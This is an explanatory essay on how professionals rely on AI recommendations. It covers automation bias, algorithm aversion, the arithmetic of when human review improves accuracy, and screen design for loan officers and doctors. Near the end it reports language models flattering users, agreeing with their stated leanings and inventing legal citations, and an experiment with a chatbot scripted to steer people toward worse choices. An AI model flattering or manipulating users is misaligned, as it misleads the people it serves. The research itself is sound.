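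Doctors given the error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, doctors lost about 28 points on each. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases in the group given flawed recommendations, against 90.5 per cent in the other group.

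The doctors did not have to use the recommendations, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of each group consulted them. They had more than 12 minutes per case, so extreme time pressure is an unlikely explanation. It is more likely that many of them saw no reason to doubt the recommendations.

All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training that covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The training didn't make them immune to flawed recommendations. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given flawed recommendations did worse than they would have alone.

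A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), involved 72 doctors with AI training and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. This time all the doctors had access to recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic-light colour for each case, which the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result suggests that trained doctors can reject more wrong advice when they are shown which recommendations to check. Because both groups received wrong advice, the trial doesn't show how much that advice reduced their accuracy.

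### Rejecting right recommendations

Dietvorst and colleagues gave the best-known explanation for underreliance when they attributed algorithm aversion to a loss of confidence after a visible mistake. In their experiments, people made forecasts, such as how well business-school students would perform, then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who rejected the model after watching it were right that it was imperfect, but its imperfection was a poor reason to choose a forecaster who made larger errors.

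Underreliance can occur even when people have never seen the AI make a mistake. In Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters, one group had an AI that was always right. These recruiters were told that it was correct more than 99 per cent of the time, and they could check its accuracy in eight practice rounds with feedback. They still rejected about 15 per cent of its recommendations, and their final accuracy was about 85 per cent. They were probably overconfident in their own judgement or reluctant to hand over the decision.

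The always-right AI helped experienced recruiters less, raising their accuracy by only 11 percentage points, compared with about 17 for less experienced ones. Experience had helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions, but it may also lead people to resist right ones. An organisation that assigns its most senior staff to review a very accurate system may therefore lose some of the system's benefit.

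Doctors have also failed to benefit from a model that outperformed them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, half of them with access to a language model. The median score was 76 per cent with access and 74 per cent without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have rejected the model's right answers, but others may never have seen them because they asked it poor questions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that more recent work suggests doctors may benefit more when they receive AI training or when the model is part of a collaborative workflow.

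Reluctance to follow an algorithm can occasionally improve decisions. In Dell'Acqua's model, a reviewer who underestimates the AI checks more often and so catches more errors. This result follows from the model's assumption that a reviewer who checks is always right. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this assumption rules out the case where an overconfident reviewer overrides a more accurate system.

Some overrides also come from knowledge of the case. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-maltreatment hotline in the United States where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had caused some scores to be miscalculated. The call screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They had other information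 about each family, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. Someone who looked only at the number of overrides might have mistaken this for algorithm aversion.

### How far the experiments apply to professional work

Most experiments on reliance don't involve professionals, and some don't involve a real AI. About seven of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed simulated the AI instead of building one. In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) review how realistic the decision tasks were and conclude that the research largely overlooks the need to replicate realistic decisions.

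There is strong evidence that professionals accept wrong recommendations, with large effects among radiologists reading mammograms and doctors diagnosing written cases. The evidence that a better AI makes professionals less accurate is much weaker, because it rests mainly on the borderline result among recruiters. Professionals also reject right recommendations, as the recruiters with the always-right AI did. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute such rejections to a loss of confidence after a visible error, but their experiments were with lay people.

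These effects are unlikely to be the same size in ordinary work. Suppose a very experienced radiologist behaved as in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, but with an AI that gave a wrong suggestion on only 2 per cent of images. Those errors would lower her overall accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with an always-right AI. They could still do serious harm if they fell on images with cancer. She might also check less because the AI was so reliable, and over several years might lose some of the skill needed to catch its errors.

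The participants' decisions also had no real consequences. The doctors' patients were fictitious, and the recruiters risked at most a 20-dollar bonus. People may be more careful when a mistake could harm a patient or end a career. But a doctor in a clinic may also be less careful, because she is interrupted, has a queue and has used the system hundreds of times. Vinas and colleagues warn that their task may be too artificial to generalise to clinical work, where doctors know the patient's history and have more than two options.

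Evidence from real clinics is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the notes showed no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This makes it unlikely that the doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the researchers didn't deliberately include wrong advice, and accepting an occasional bad suggestion would hardly change the overall pattern of the notes.

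## Deciding which cases a person should review, and with what authority

Loan officers accept some of an AI model's wrong recommendations and reject some of its right ones, so a bank has to decide which files they should review and what they may do with them. The best arrangement depends mainly on how accurate the model is, what each kind of error costs and whether the officers know anything the model doesn't.

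### Five ways to divide the work

Under full automation, the model decides every case, which is cheap and consistent. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) points out that a system has to act without human review when it and a person have no time to communicate before each action.

At the other extreme, an officer decides every file with the model's advice, as in most of the experiments described so far. She can use soft information on any file, and every applicant gets a decision from a person. However, *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, notes that this approach does not scale because a person has to make each decision.

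A bank can also automate decisions on files where the model's confidence is high and refer the rest to an officer. She then spends her time on the files where errors are most likely, provided that the model's confidence reliably predicts its accuracy.

Another option is to have the officer and the model judge each file independently, with a second officer settling disagreements. The first officer doesn't see the model's recommendation, so she can't anchor on it. In the earlier example of 1,000 loan files, the two would agree on 700, and nobody would review those again, even though both would be wrong on 100 of them. For the arrangement to be more accurate than the model alone, the second officer would have to be right on more than 200 of the 300 disagreements. The bank would also be paying for 1,300 human decisions, so this option makes most sense when errors are very costly and the officer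 and the model rarely make the same ones.

Finally, the officer may have authority only to stop or escalate. She can block a loan that the model would approve, or pass it to a senior colleague, but she can't approve an applicant the model has declined. This limits the damage her mistakes can do, but it would not have helped the baker, whom the model declined.

### When review improves accuracy

Suppose a bank's system makes 1,000 decisions between two options and gets 950 right, and a reviewer checks them all. She corrects half of the 50 errors, which adds 25 right answers, but she also wrongly overturns 5 per cent of the 950 right answers, which loses about 48. The final decisions are right in about 927 cases, 23 fewer than if the bank had used the system alone.

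Review improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. This reviewer makes 25 corrections, so she must wrongly overturn fewer than 25 of the 950 right answers, or about 2.6 per cent. In general:

break-even rate of wrongful overturning = share of errors caught × (1 − system accuracy) ÷ system accuracy

The limit tightens quickly as the system improves:

| System accuracy | Limit if she catches half the errors | Limit if she catches every error |
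|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 90% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

A reviewer who catches every error made by a 99 per cent accurate system still does net harm if she overturns more than about one in 100 of its right answers. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters rejected about 15 per cent of the recommendations of an AI that was always right.

The limit changes when one kind of error costs more than the other. Suppose all 1,000 decisions are loan approvals and 50 of the borrowers will default. As in the baker's bank, a default costs ten units and a good loan earns one. By blocking 25 of the bad loans, the officer saves 250 units, so she could turn away up to 250 of the 950 good borrowers, or 26 per cent, before review lost the bank money. If the costs were reversed, so that each error she introduced was ten times as bad as each one she corrected, the limit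 would fall to about 0.26 per cent. This is the best argument for stop-only authority, because it lets the officer prevent the more expensive error and introduce only the cheaper one. But the calculation counts only the bank's money, and the good borrowers she turned away might weigh the two errors differently.

Review also takes time. Suppose the officer is more careful and wrongly overturns only 1 per cent of right answers. She corrects 25 errors and introduces nine or ten, for a net gain of about 15. At ten minutes a file, 1,000 files take 167 hours, or about 11 hours for each net error avoided.

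### Referring the uncertain cases

Referring only some cases to a reviewer can make her useful even if she would do harm by reviewing them all. Suppose that the 200 files on which the model is least certain contain 40 of its 50 errors, and the officer sees only those 200. If she again catches half the errors and overturns 5 per cent of the right answers, she corrects 20 errors and introduces eight. The number of correct decisions rises from 950 to 962, with a fifth of the work, whereas it fell to about 927 when she reviewed every file.

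That result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the model's uncertainty identifies its errors. The model is confident in the ten errors it makes among the other 800 files, and no officer will see them. The second is that the officer performs as well on the referred files as on ordinary ones, although files that are hard for the model may be hard for her too.

A bank therefore has to check the decisions it releases without review. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) treats this as the statistical problem of automating as much as possible while keeping the error rate among released answers below a set limit. Experts evaluate a sample of answers, and the results determine which answers the system may release and which it must escalate. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 100 released decisions are wrong, a bank would have to check about 300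 of them at random and find no errors. In lending, it would also have to wait for the loans to mature or accept an expert's opinion as the right answer.

### What a reviewer has to add

A reviewer needs some advantage over the system to get most of her overrides right. She may have information it lacks, such as the burst pipe that closed the bakery, or she may interpret the same information differently and so make different errors. If she made exactly the same errors as the system, she would never override it.

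*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment at an American car-parts retailer. Kesavan and colleagues found that letting people adjust the forecasts used by a stock-ordering algorithm raised profits by 4.92 per cent on average. The benefit was especially large for high-margin products and those with little sales history, where the algorithm had less data to learn from.

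But an advantage on some cases helps only if the reviewer can tell which cases they are. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) shows that, in general, nobody can tell from the predictions alone whether the human or the AI has the advantage on a case, even if both give calibrated probabilities. An exception is when one of them is completely certain and therefore safe to follow. Otherwise, a rule such as "go with whoever is more confident" is not guaranteed to work, so the bank needs evidence about who does better on which types of file.

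In three experiments described in the same special issue, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people forecasting demand tended to take a fixed average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, whether or not they had useful private information. As a result, they followed the algorithm too closely when their information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem.

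### Radiologists with AI predictions and patient histories

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of extra information with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays under four conditions: with the image alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history, which the AI did not have, included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes on why the patient needed an X-ray. The researchers judged each diagnosis against the combined assessments of five experienced chest specialists.

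The AI used an algorithm published in 2019 and was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' performance on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though their estimates moved towards those predictions. The predictions improved their performance when the AI was highly confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain.

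Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own judgement even though both were based on the same X-ray. A loan officer could make the second mistake with the baker. Suppose she starts with odds of nine to one, or 90 per cent, that the baker will repay. A gap in the baker's income should cut the odds to three to one, or 75 per cent. The model's score already reflects the gap and is also 75 per cent. If the officer treats that score as new evidence, she counts the gap twice and cuts the odds to one to one, or 50 per cent.

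In the researchers' model, people who give the AI too little weight lose some of its value but still do better with it than without it. People who double count can do worse with it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that once the AI is accurate enough, it does better alone than a person who double counts does with its help. If the two have largely the same information, the AI reaches that level as soon as it is better than the unassisted person. If their information overlaps less, it has to be better by some margin.

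Agarwal and colleagues then calculated how best to divide the cases between radiologists and AI, considering both accuracy and radiologists' time. For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who had not seen its prediction. If radiologists had correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own information, many more cases would have gone to radiologists with AI assistance. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025) reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's authors, and Eric Topol have called for clearly separate roles for radiologists and AI.

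The experiment suggests that a loan officer may do better on a referred file if she doesn't see the uncertain score that caused the referral. A bank would need to test this first, because loan officers may not make the same mistakes as radiologists.

### Whether people and AI do better together

The radiology result fits a wider pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The shortfall was 0.27 standard deviations in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a loan officer does.

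Much depended on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments show the contrast:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

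Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. More than 95 per cent of the systems they studied gave a person the final decision, so the results provide little evidence about other arrangements. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Those combinations did slightly better than whichever of the two did better alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

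An organisation can choose the better of a person and an AI only if it knows in advance which one that is, so the results don't mean that combining the two is usually a mistake. Picking the higher of two measured scores afterwards also tends to overstate the winner's performance, particularly when the scores are close.

The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, which yielded 1,955 results. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks,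 although this may reflect other features of those experiments. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

### Pretrial risk scores

Few of these experiments concern decisions with real consequences. An exception is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses interim data from the trial. At a first hearing, the judge either released an arrested person on a signature or required cash bail. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on risk scores, which a formula calculated from the person's age and criminal history.

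As with declined loan applicants, nobody can observe what people given cash bail would have done if released on a signature. Randomising which cases come with scores partly solves this problem, because the two groups should contain the same share of people who would commit a new crime if released on a signature. If the judge releases fewer of those people when the scores are available, he or she must be giving cash bail to more of them. The researchers could therefore measure the difference in error rates between the two groups, but not either error rate itself. For the recommendation alone, which never decided a case, they could calculate only a range.

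Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases and found that the judge disagreed with the recommendation in about 30 per cent of cases without seeing it and about 25 per cent after seeing it. The judge's accuracy did not change significantly. Following the recommendation automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. Replacing the judge with a large language model also produced worse decisions. The researchers present these results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

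Here the person was better than the system, and the system's advice added no measurable benefit. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider evidence and concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Reasons for review other than accuracy

An organisation may want a person to review decisions even if the review doesn't make them more accurate, and the law sometimes requires a review. One reason is accountability, since someone should be able to explain why the bank declined the baker and answer for the decision if it was careless. A related reason is contestability, which means the baker can appeal to someone with the power to change the decision. She might reasonably value that even if most appeals fail.

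People can also deal with cases the system was never built for. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) mentions AI's difficulty with infrequent changes in its inputs as one argument for keeping people involved. If a flood closes every shop in a town, a bank's model might classify them as hundreds of failing businesses.

Reviewers can also limit the damage when a system fails. Suppose a broken data feed cuts the model's accuracy from 95 to 70 per cent. The reviewer who catches half the errors and overturns 5 per cent of right answers now corrects 150 errors in 1,000 files and introduces 35, a net gain of 115 right answers. When the model works properly, she causes a net loss of about 22 per 1,000. Reviewing every file all year therefore improves overall accuracy only if the fault affects more than about 16 per cent of files. It would usually be cheaper to monitor the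 model for faults and bring in reviewers when one appears, though the bank would still need officers who had kept up their skills by deciding some files themselves.

### The cost of a nominal reviewer

These arguments assume that the reviewer can change the result. An officer who must clear 300 files in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. She can't telephone the baker, and she will probably approve whatever the model recommends. The bank has then paid for a review that didn't happen, and the applicant believes that someone considered her case. If the decision later proves indefensible, the officer takes the blame for an error she had no real chance of catching.

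Human involvement can also make people more willing to accept a decision without making the decision better. Yang and colleagues tested this at a large German savings bank in 2021. They first asked 27 bankers whether customers should invest in certain personal loans. Each banker saw an AI's risk assessment and had the final say. The bankers' recommendations were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). With so few bankers, the experiment can't rule out a modest loss of accuracy.

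The researchers then gave advice on ten loans to 130 customers in three groups. One group received the AI's advice. The other two received the advice that bankers had most often given with the AI's help, but the researchers told one of these groups only about the banker. The AI and the bankers were each right on seven of the ten loans. Customers who knew that a banker had worked with the AI followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often than those who received it from the AI alone. Customers who were told only about the banker followed the advice about as often as those who were told about both, so the difference probably didn't come from a belief that a banker and an AI make a better team. A follow-up experiment online suggested that emotional trust in the adviser was the reason.

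Greater trust benefited these customers. Their payoffs were an estimated 45 per cent higher than those of the AI-only group, with an uncertainty range of roughly 10 to 90 per cent. Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust could hurt customers if the AI were unreliable. A reviewer who doesn't properly check the advice makes that danger worse, because her presence still reassures customers.

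## Designing what the reviewer sees and in what order

A loan officer with enough time and full authority can still make a bad decision because of what her screen shows. If the first thing she sees in an applicant's file is the word "decline", she may read the rest with that answer in mind. If the screen overstates the model's confidence, she may not open the bank statements. The bank chooses what appears and when, including whether she sees the model's reasons and whether she has to check something before she signs.

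### Recording a first judgement

A bank can hide the recommendation until the officer has entered her own decision. She then can't anchor on the model's answer, and the bank gets a record of her unaided decision, which it needs to measure her reliance. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a clinical review, recommends that doctors make an independent first assessment to preserve their own reasoning.

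As noted earlier, it is disputed whether a first judgement also improves the final decision, and making a first judgement takes as long as deciding without AI. A bank could save time by asking for one only where officers often have information that isn't in the model's inputs, and for a random sample of other files for measurement.

The officer can also record how sure she is, but that helps only if her confidence tracks her accuracy. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), researchers helped some participants match their confidence to their accuracy. When these participants disagreed with the AI, they more often chose whichever answer had the higher confidence, their own or the AI's. Their reliance on the AI became more appropriate in some respects but not others.

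Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, report that offloading stages of a decision to an AI impaired people's confidence calibration, or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. An officer who receives a summary of the file along with the AI's recommendation may therefore be worse at judging when to override that recommendation.

### Showing confidence

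A confidence score is calibrated if, among the cases marked 80 per cent, about 80 in 100 are right. Suppose the bank uses an AI to work out applicants' monthly income from their bank statements, with a confidence score for each figure. The officer has 400 files but time to check only 200, so she checks the 200 with the lowest scores.

| Files | Stated confidence | Wrong figures if both scores are calibrated | Wrong figures if the higher score is overconfident |
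|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 200 | 95% | 10 | 60 |

If both scores are calibrated and she catches every error in the files she checks, ten wrong figures get through. In the last column, the AI is right on only 70 per cent of the files it marks 95 per cent, so 60 wrong figures get through if she still checks the other pile. If she checked the files marked 95 per cent instead, 40 would get through.

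If every score were ten points too high, the officer would still check the right pile first. But a rule that released every file with a score above 90 per cent without a check would let through files on which the AI was right only a little more than 80 per cent of the time.

Calibrated confidence scores don't always help the officer decide which files to check. An AI that is right on 80 per cent of files and marks every file "80 per cent" is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which files are more likely to be wrong. Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, call the ability to give scores that reliably separate right predictions from wrong ones "metacognitive sensitivity". A bank that compares two systems should test for this as well as for accuracy.

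Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match whether it is right. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The researchers called its confidence calibrated on the eight puzzles where it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated on the seven where it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The other five answers were labeled medium confidence.

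| | Calibrated puzzles | Miscalibrated puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after the advice | +20 points | +2 points |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Conservatism bias here means what Campagner and colleagues call self-anchoring bias. The largest effect was on right answers that the AI gave with low confidence. In those cases, people who had started with a wrong answer mostly kept it.

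These results show that people respond strongly to confidence labels, but a bank would probably gain less from recalibrating its model than the results suggest. Fregosi and colleagues define calibration for each puzzle, but it is usually defined over a whole set of cases. A perfectly calibrated system is still wrong on five of every 100 cases it marks as 95 per cent confident, and each of those five would count as miscalibrated under their definition. They are therefore comparing cases where the label correctly indicated whether the AI was right with cases where it was misleading. The puzzles also differed between the two conditions and came in a fixed order, so some of the gap may be due to their difficulty.

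*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) comes closer to the bank's choice because it gave different groups AI systems with different calibration. Participants with an overconfident AI had a misuse rate of 41 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for those with a well-calibrated one. Only 26 per cent of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident.

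Someone who recognised that an AI was overconfident could correct for it. *Learning to Trust* (2026) is an experiment on whether people learn to do this from experience. In its design, the best policy is to treat the standard AI's answer as right when its stated confidence is above 50 per cent, but the threshold for the overconfident AI is 75 per cent. A loan officer would struggle to find such a threshold herself, because defaults may take years to appear. The bank has the records of thousands of files, so it should make the correction before showing her the score.

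Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found that making an AI appear more confident than it was could improve people's accuracy. Fregosi and colleagues attribute this to limits in how people interpret probabilities. Exaggerating confidence could help a bank officer who ignores a good model, but it would also make her more likely to follow the model when it is wrong. The bank would also have to hide from its officers what the confidence score really meant.

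Fregosi and colleagues used labels because people disagree about what a percentage means, and even researchers have treated 75 per cent as "high" in one experiment and "medium" in another. But a label doesn't show how often the system is wrong. A bank could give the officer the count behind the label, such as "the system was right on 158 of the last 200 files with this score".

### Explaining the recommendation

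Bansal and colleagues (2021), whose law-school-test experiment Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. An officer who can see the model's reasons may therefore not notice when they are bad.

One possible reason is that people take an explanation as a sign of competence. *User Reliance on AI Support for Collaborative Partner Selection* (Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 397 people used AI support to design an ideal partner for a joint task. Richer support, such as an explanation, made the AI seem more capable, and people who thought it more intellectually capable relied on it more. Greater reliance does not help when the AI is wrong. The sepsis review describes a randomised study in which a systematically biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less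 accurate, and explanations did not fully restore their accuracy.

Explanations have worked better when they made the AI's answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Solving a hard maze takes a while, but checking whether a highlighted route hits a wall takes seconds, and under such conditions explanations reduced overreliance. Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer.

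The two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* fit this account. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Some saw a full explanation of the AI's suggestion. Others saw only part of one, which the researchers hoped would make them think harder. Partial explanations reduced overreliance, but full ones reduced it more. When people can check each step of an explanation themselves, as they could here, leaving some of it out seems only to make checking harder.

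Schemmer and colleagues tested a kind of explanation that is harder to verify. In their hotel-review experiment, half of the 200 participants saw only the model's prediction. The other half also saw the words that had influenced it, with highlighting to show the direction and strength of each word's influence. A reader can see that a word influenced the prediction, but not whether that word is a sign of a fake review.

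| | Verdict alone | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept a right first answer despite wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Change in accuracy after the advice | −1.6 points | +2.5 points |

The highlights made people more willing to accept right advice (p = 0.05) and did not significantly change their resistance to wrong advice (p = 0.54). The two rates added up to about 108 per cent with the highlights and 101 per cent without them, so people seem to have become slightly better at telling good advice from bad. But the increase in acceptance is only borderline significant, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest drop in resistance to wrong advice. Even with these explanations, people's final accuracy was only 56 per cent.

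For the baker's file, a list of the model's most heavily weighted factors would resemble the highlighted words. A line such as "income below £200 in March, April and May", with a link to those pages of the bank statement, would be more like the highlighted route. The officer could confirm it in seconds, and it would show her what she needs to ask the baker. The line still couldn't include the burst pipe, because the model never had that information.

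### Flagging unusual files

A model can give a wrong recommendation with high confidence when a file, such as one from the flooded town in the earlier example, looks nothing like those it was trained on. A separate check can compare each file with the training data and warn the officer when they differ greatly. The warning is most useful if it describes the difference, for example "40 applicants from this postcode reported no income in the same month".

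The bank also has to decide how sensitive the flag should be. Suppose that 50 of the model's recommendations on 1,000 files are wrong. A narrow flag marks 40 files, 16 of which have wrong recommendations, so two in five warnings are correct. A broader flag marks 300 files and catches 30 errors, 14 more than the narrow one, but nine in ten of its warnings are false alarms. The officer may start to dismiss them, as people dismiss security warnings on a computer.

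A missing flag can mislead too. In the prescribing experiment described earlier, people missed more errors when the software raised no alert than when they worked without it. A green tick on every unflagged file would encourage the same mistake, so leaving those files unmarked is safer.

### Adding a pause or a required check

Designers can also make the officer stop and think. Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt intuitive judgements and push people to think analytically.

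Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, make their own decision first, or wait 30 seconds.

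| Share of participants' choices that identified the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, though people still did much worse than those who had never seen its advice. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right. None of the three designs did significantly better than the others, so deciding first had no clear advantage over simply waiting.

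People found the forcing designs more complex, but not more mentally demanding. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking got most of the benefit, but they also liked and trusted these designs less. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals in healthcare and law to tolerate such friction better than consumers do. That is plausible for one difficult case, but less so when a reviewer has already worked through dozens of files that day.

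Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) in which forcing did not reduce the influence of a biased AI on decisions about mental-health emergencies. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested forcing on people reviewing an AI's plans for a piece of writing, and suggests that combining several forcing steps may be useless or even harmful. Participants also preferred a different design from the one that worked best, so a bank that chose a screen by asking its officers which they liked could easily pick the wrong one.

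Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest measures only on the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. A 30-second wait adds more than eight hours across 1,000 files, but only 20 minutes if limited to the 40 files with a narrow flag. The sepsis review recommends a time-out when the AI's output conflicts with what the doctor finds at the bedside. A lender could likewise require a check when the recommendation conflicts with a document in the file.

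That check should produce evidence. The officer may learn something that changes her decision if she has to open the March statement or record what the baker said on the telephone, but not if she only has to tick a box that says "I have considered the recommendation".

### Advice from a language model

Language models make each of these choices harder, because they can produce fluent arguments for wrong recommendations. Ibrahim and colleagues note that these models also cannot yet reliably express uncertainty, and that their uncertainty is harder to measure than that of earlier predictive systems.

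The wording and length of a model's answer affect how much people trust it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, especially when its explanations were long. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, people's estimates moved closer to its actual accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A bank could apply this by keeping credit memos short and testing how often statements marked "probably" turn out to be true. If the model's internal confidence is unreliable, though, wording matched to it will be unreliable too.

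Many people don't check at all. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, describes an experiment in which, when people consulted an AI that was wrong, they accepted its answer in 73 per cent of trials and replaced it with the right one in 20 per cent.

Language models also tend to agree with their users. If the officer types "I'm inclined to decline this one, do you agree?", the model may supply reasons to decline, and she may mistake them for a second opinion. She should therefore record her first judgement where the model has no access to it, and ask it a neutral question. People seldom notice when a chatbot flatters them. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, participants followed the chatbot's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it flattered them, and reported the flattery as manipulative in only 4 per cent of cases.

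Sources can make a language model's claims easier to check, but only if someone opens them. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. An invented citation looks as reassuring as a real one. A credit memo would be safer if ordinary software linked each figure to its line in the bank statement and left a visible gap where it found no match.

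The *AI Watchdog* experiment also tested friction. A chatbot helped 150 people plan a trip and a work presentation, and was scripted to steer them towards particular choices, such as a more expensive hotel with a lower rating. A second AI monitored the conversation. Without warnings, people followed the steering 71.7 per cent of the time. When the monitor showed a warning at the moment of steering, the figure fell to 53.7 per cent. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the researchers detected no benefit over having no warnings. Teaching people about manipulation beforehand did not significantly reduce how often they followed the steering either.

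Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment doesn't show that the written reply did harm. Nobody had to pay for the hotel, and the chatbot was designed to manipulate, whereas an error in a credit memo is more likely to be an honest mistake. Still, a bank that plans to make officers write a justification for every file should first test whether a short, well-timed warning works as well.

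## Training and staffing the review

A link to the March bank statement helps a loan officer only if she knows what to look for and has time to look. Training can help with the first, but the bank also has to limit how many files she reviews.

### Teaching where the system fails

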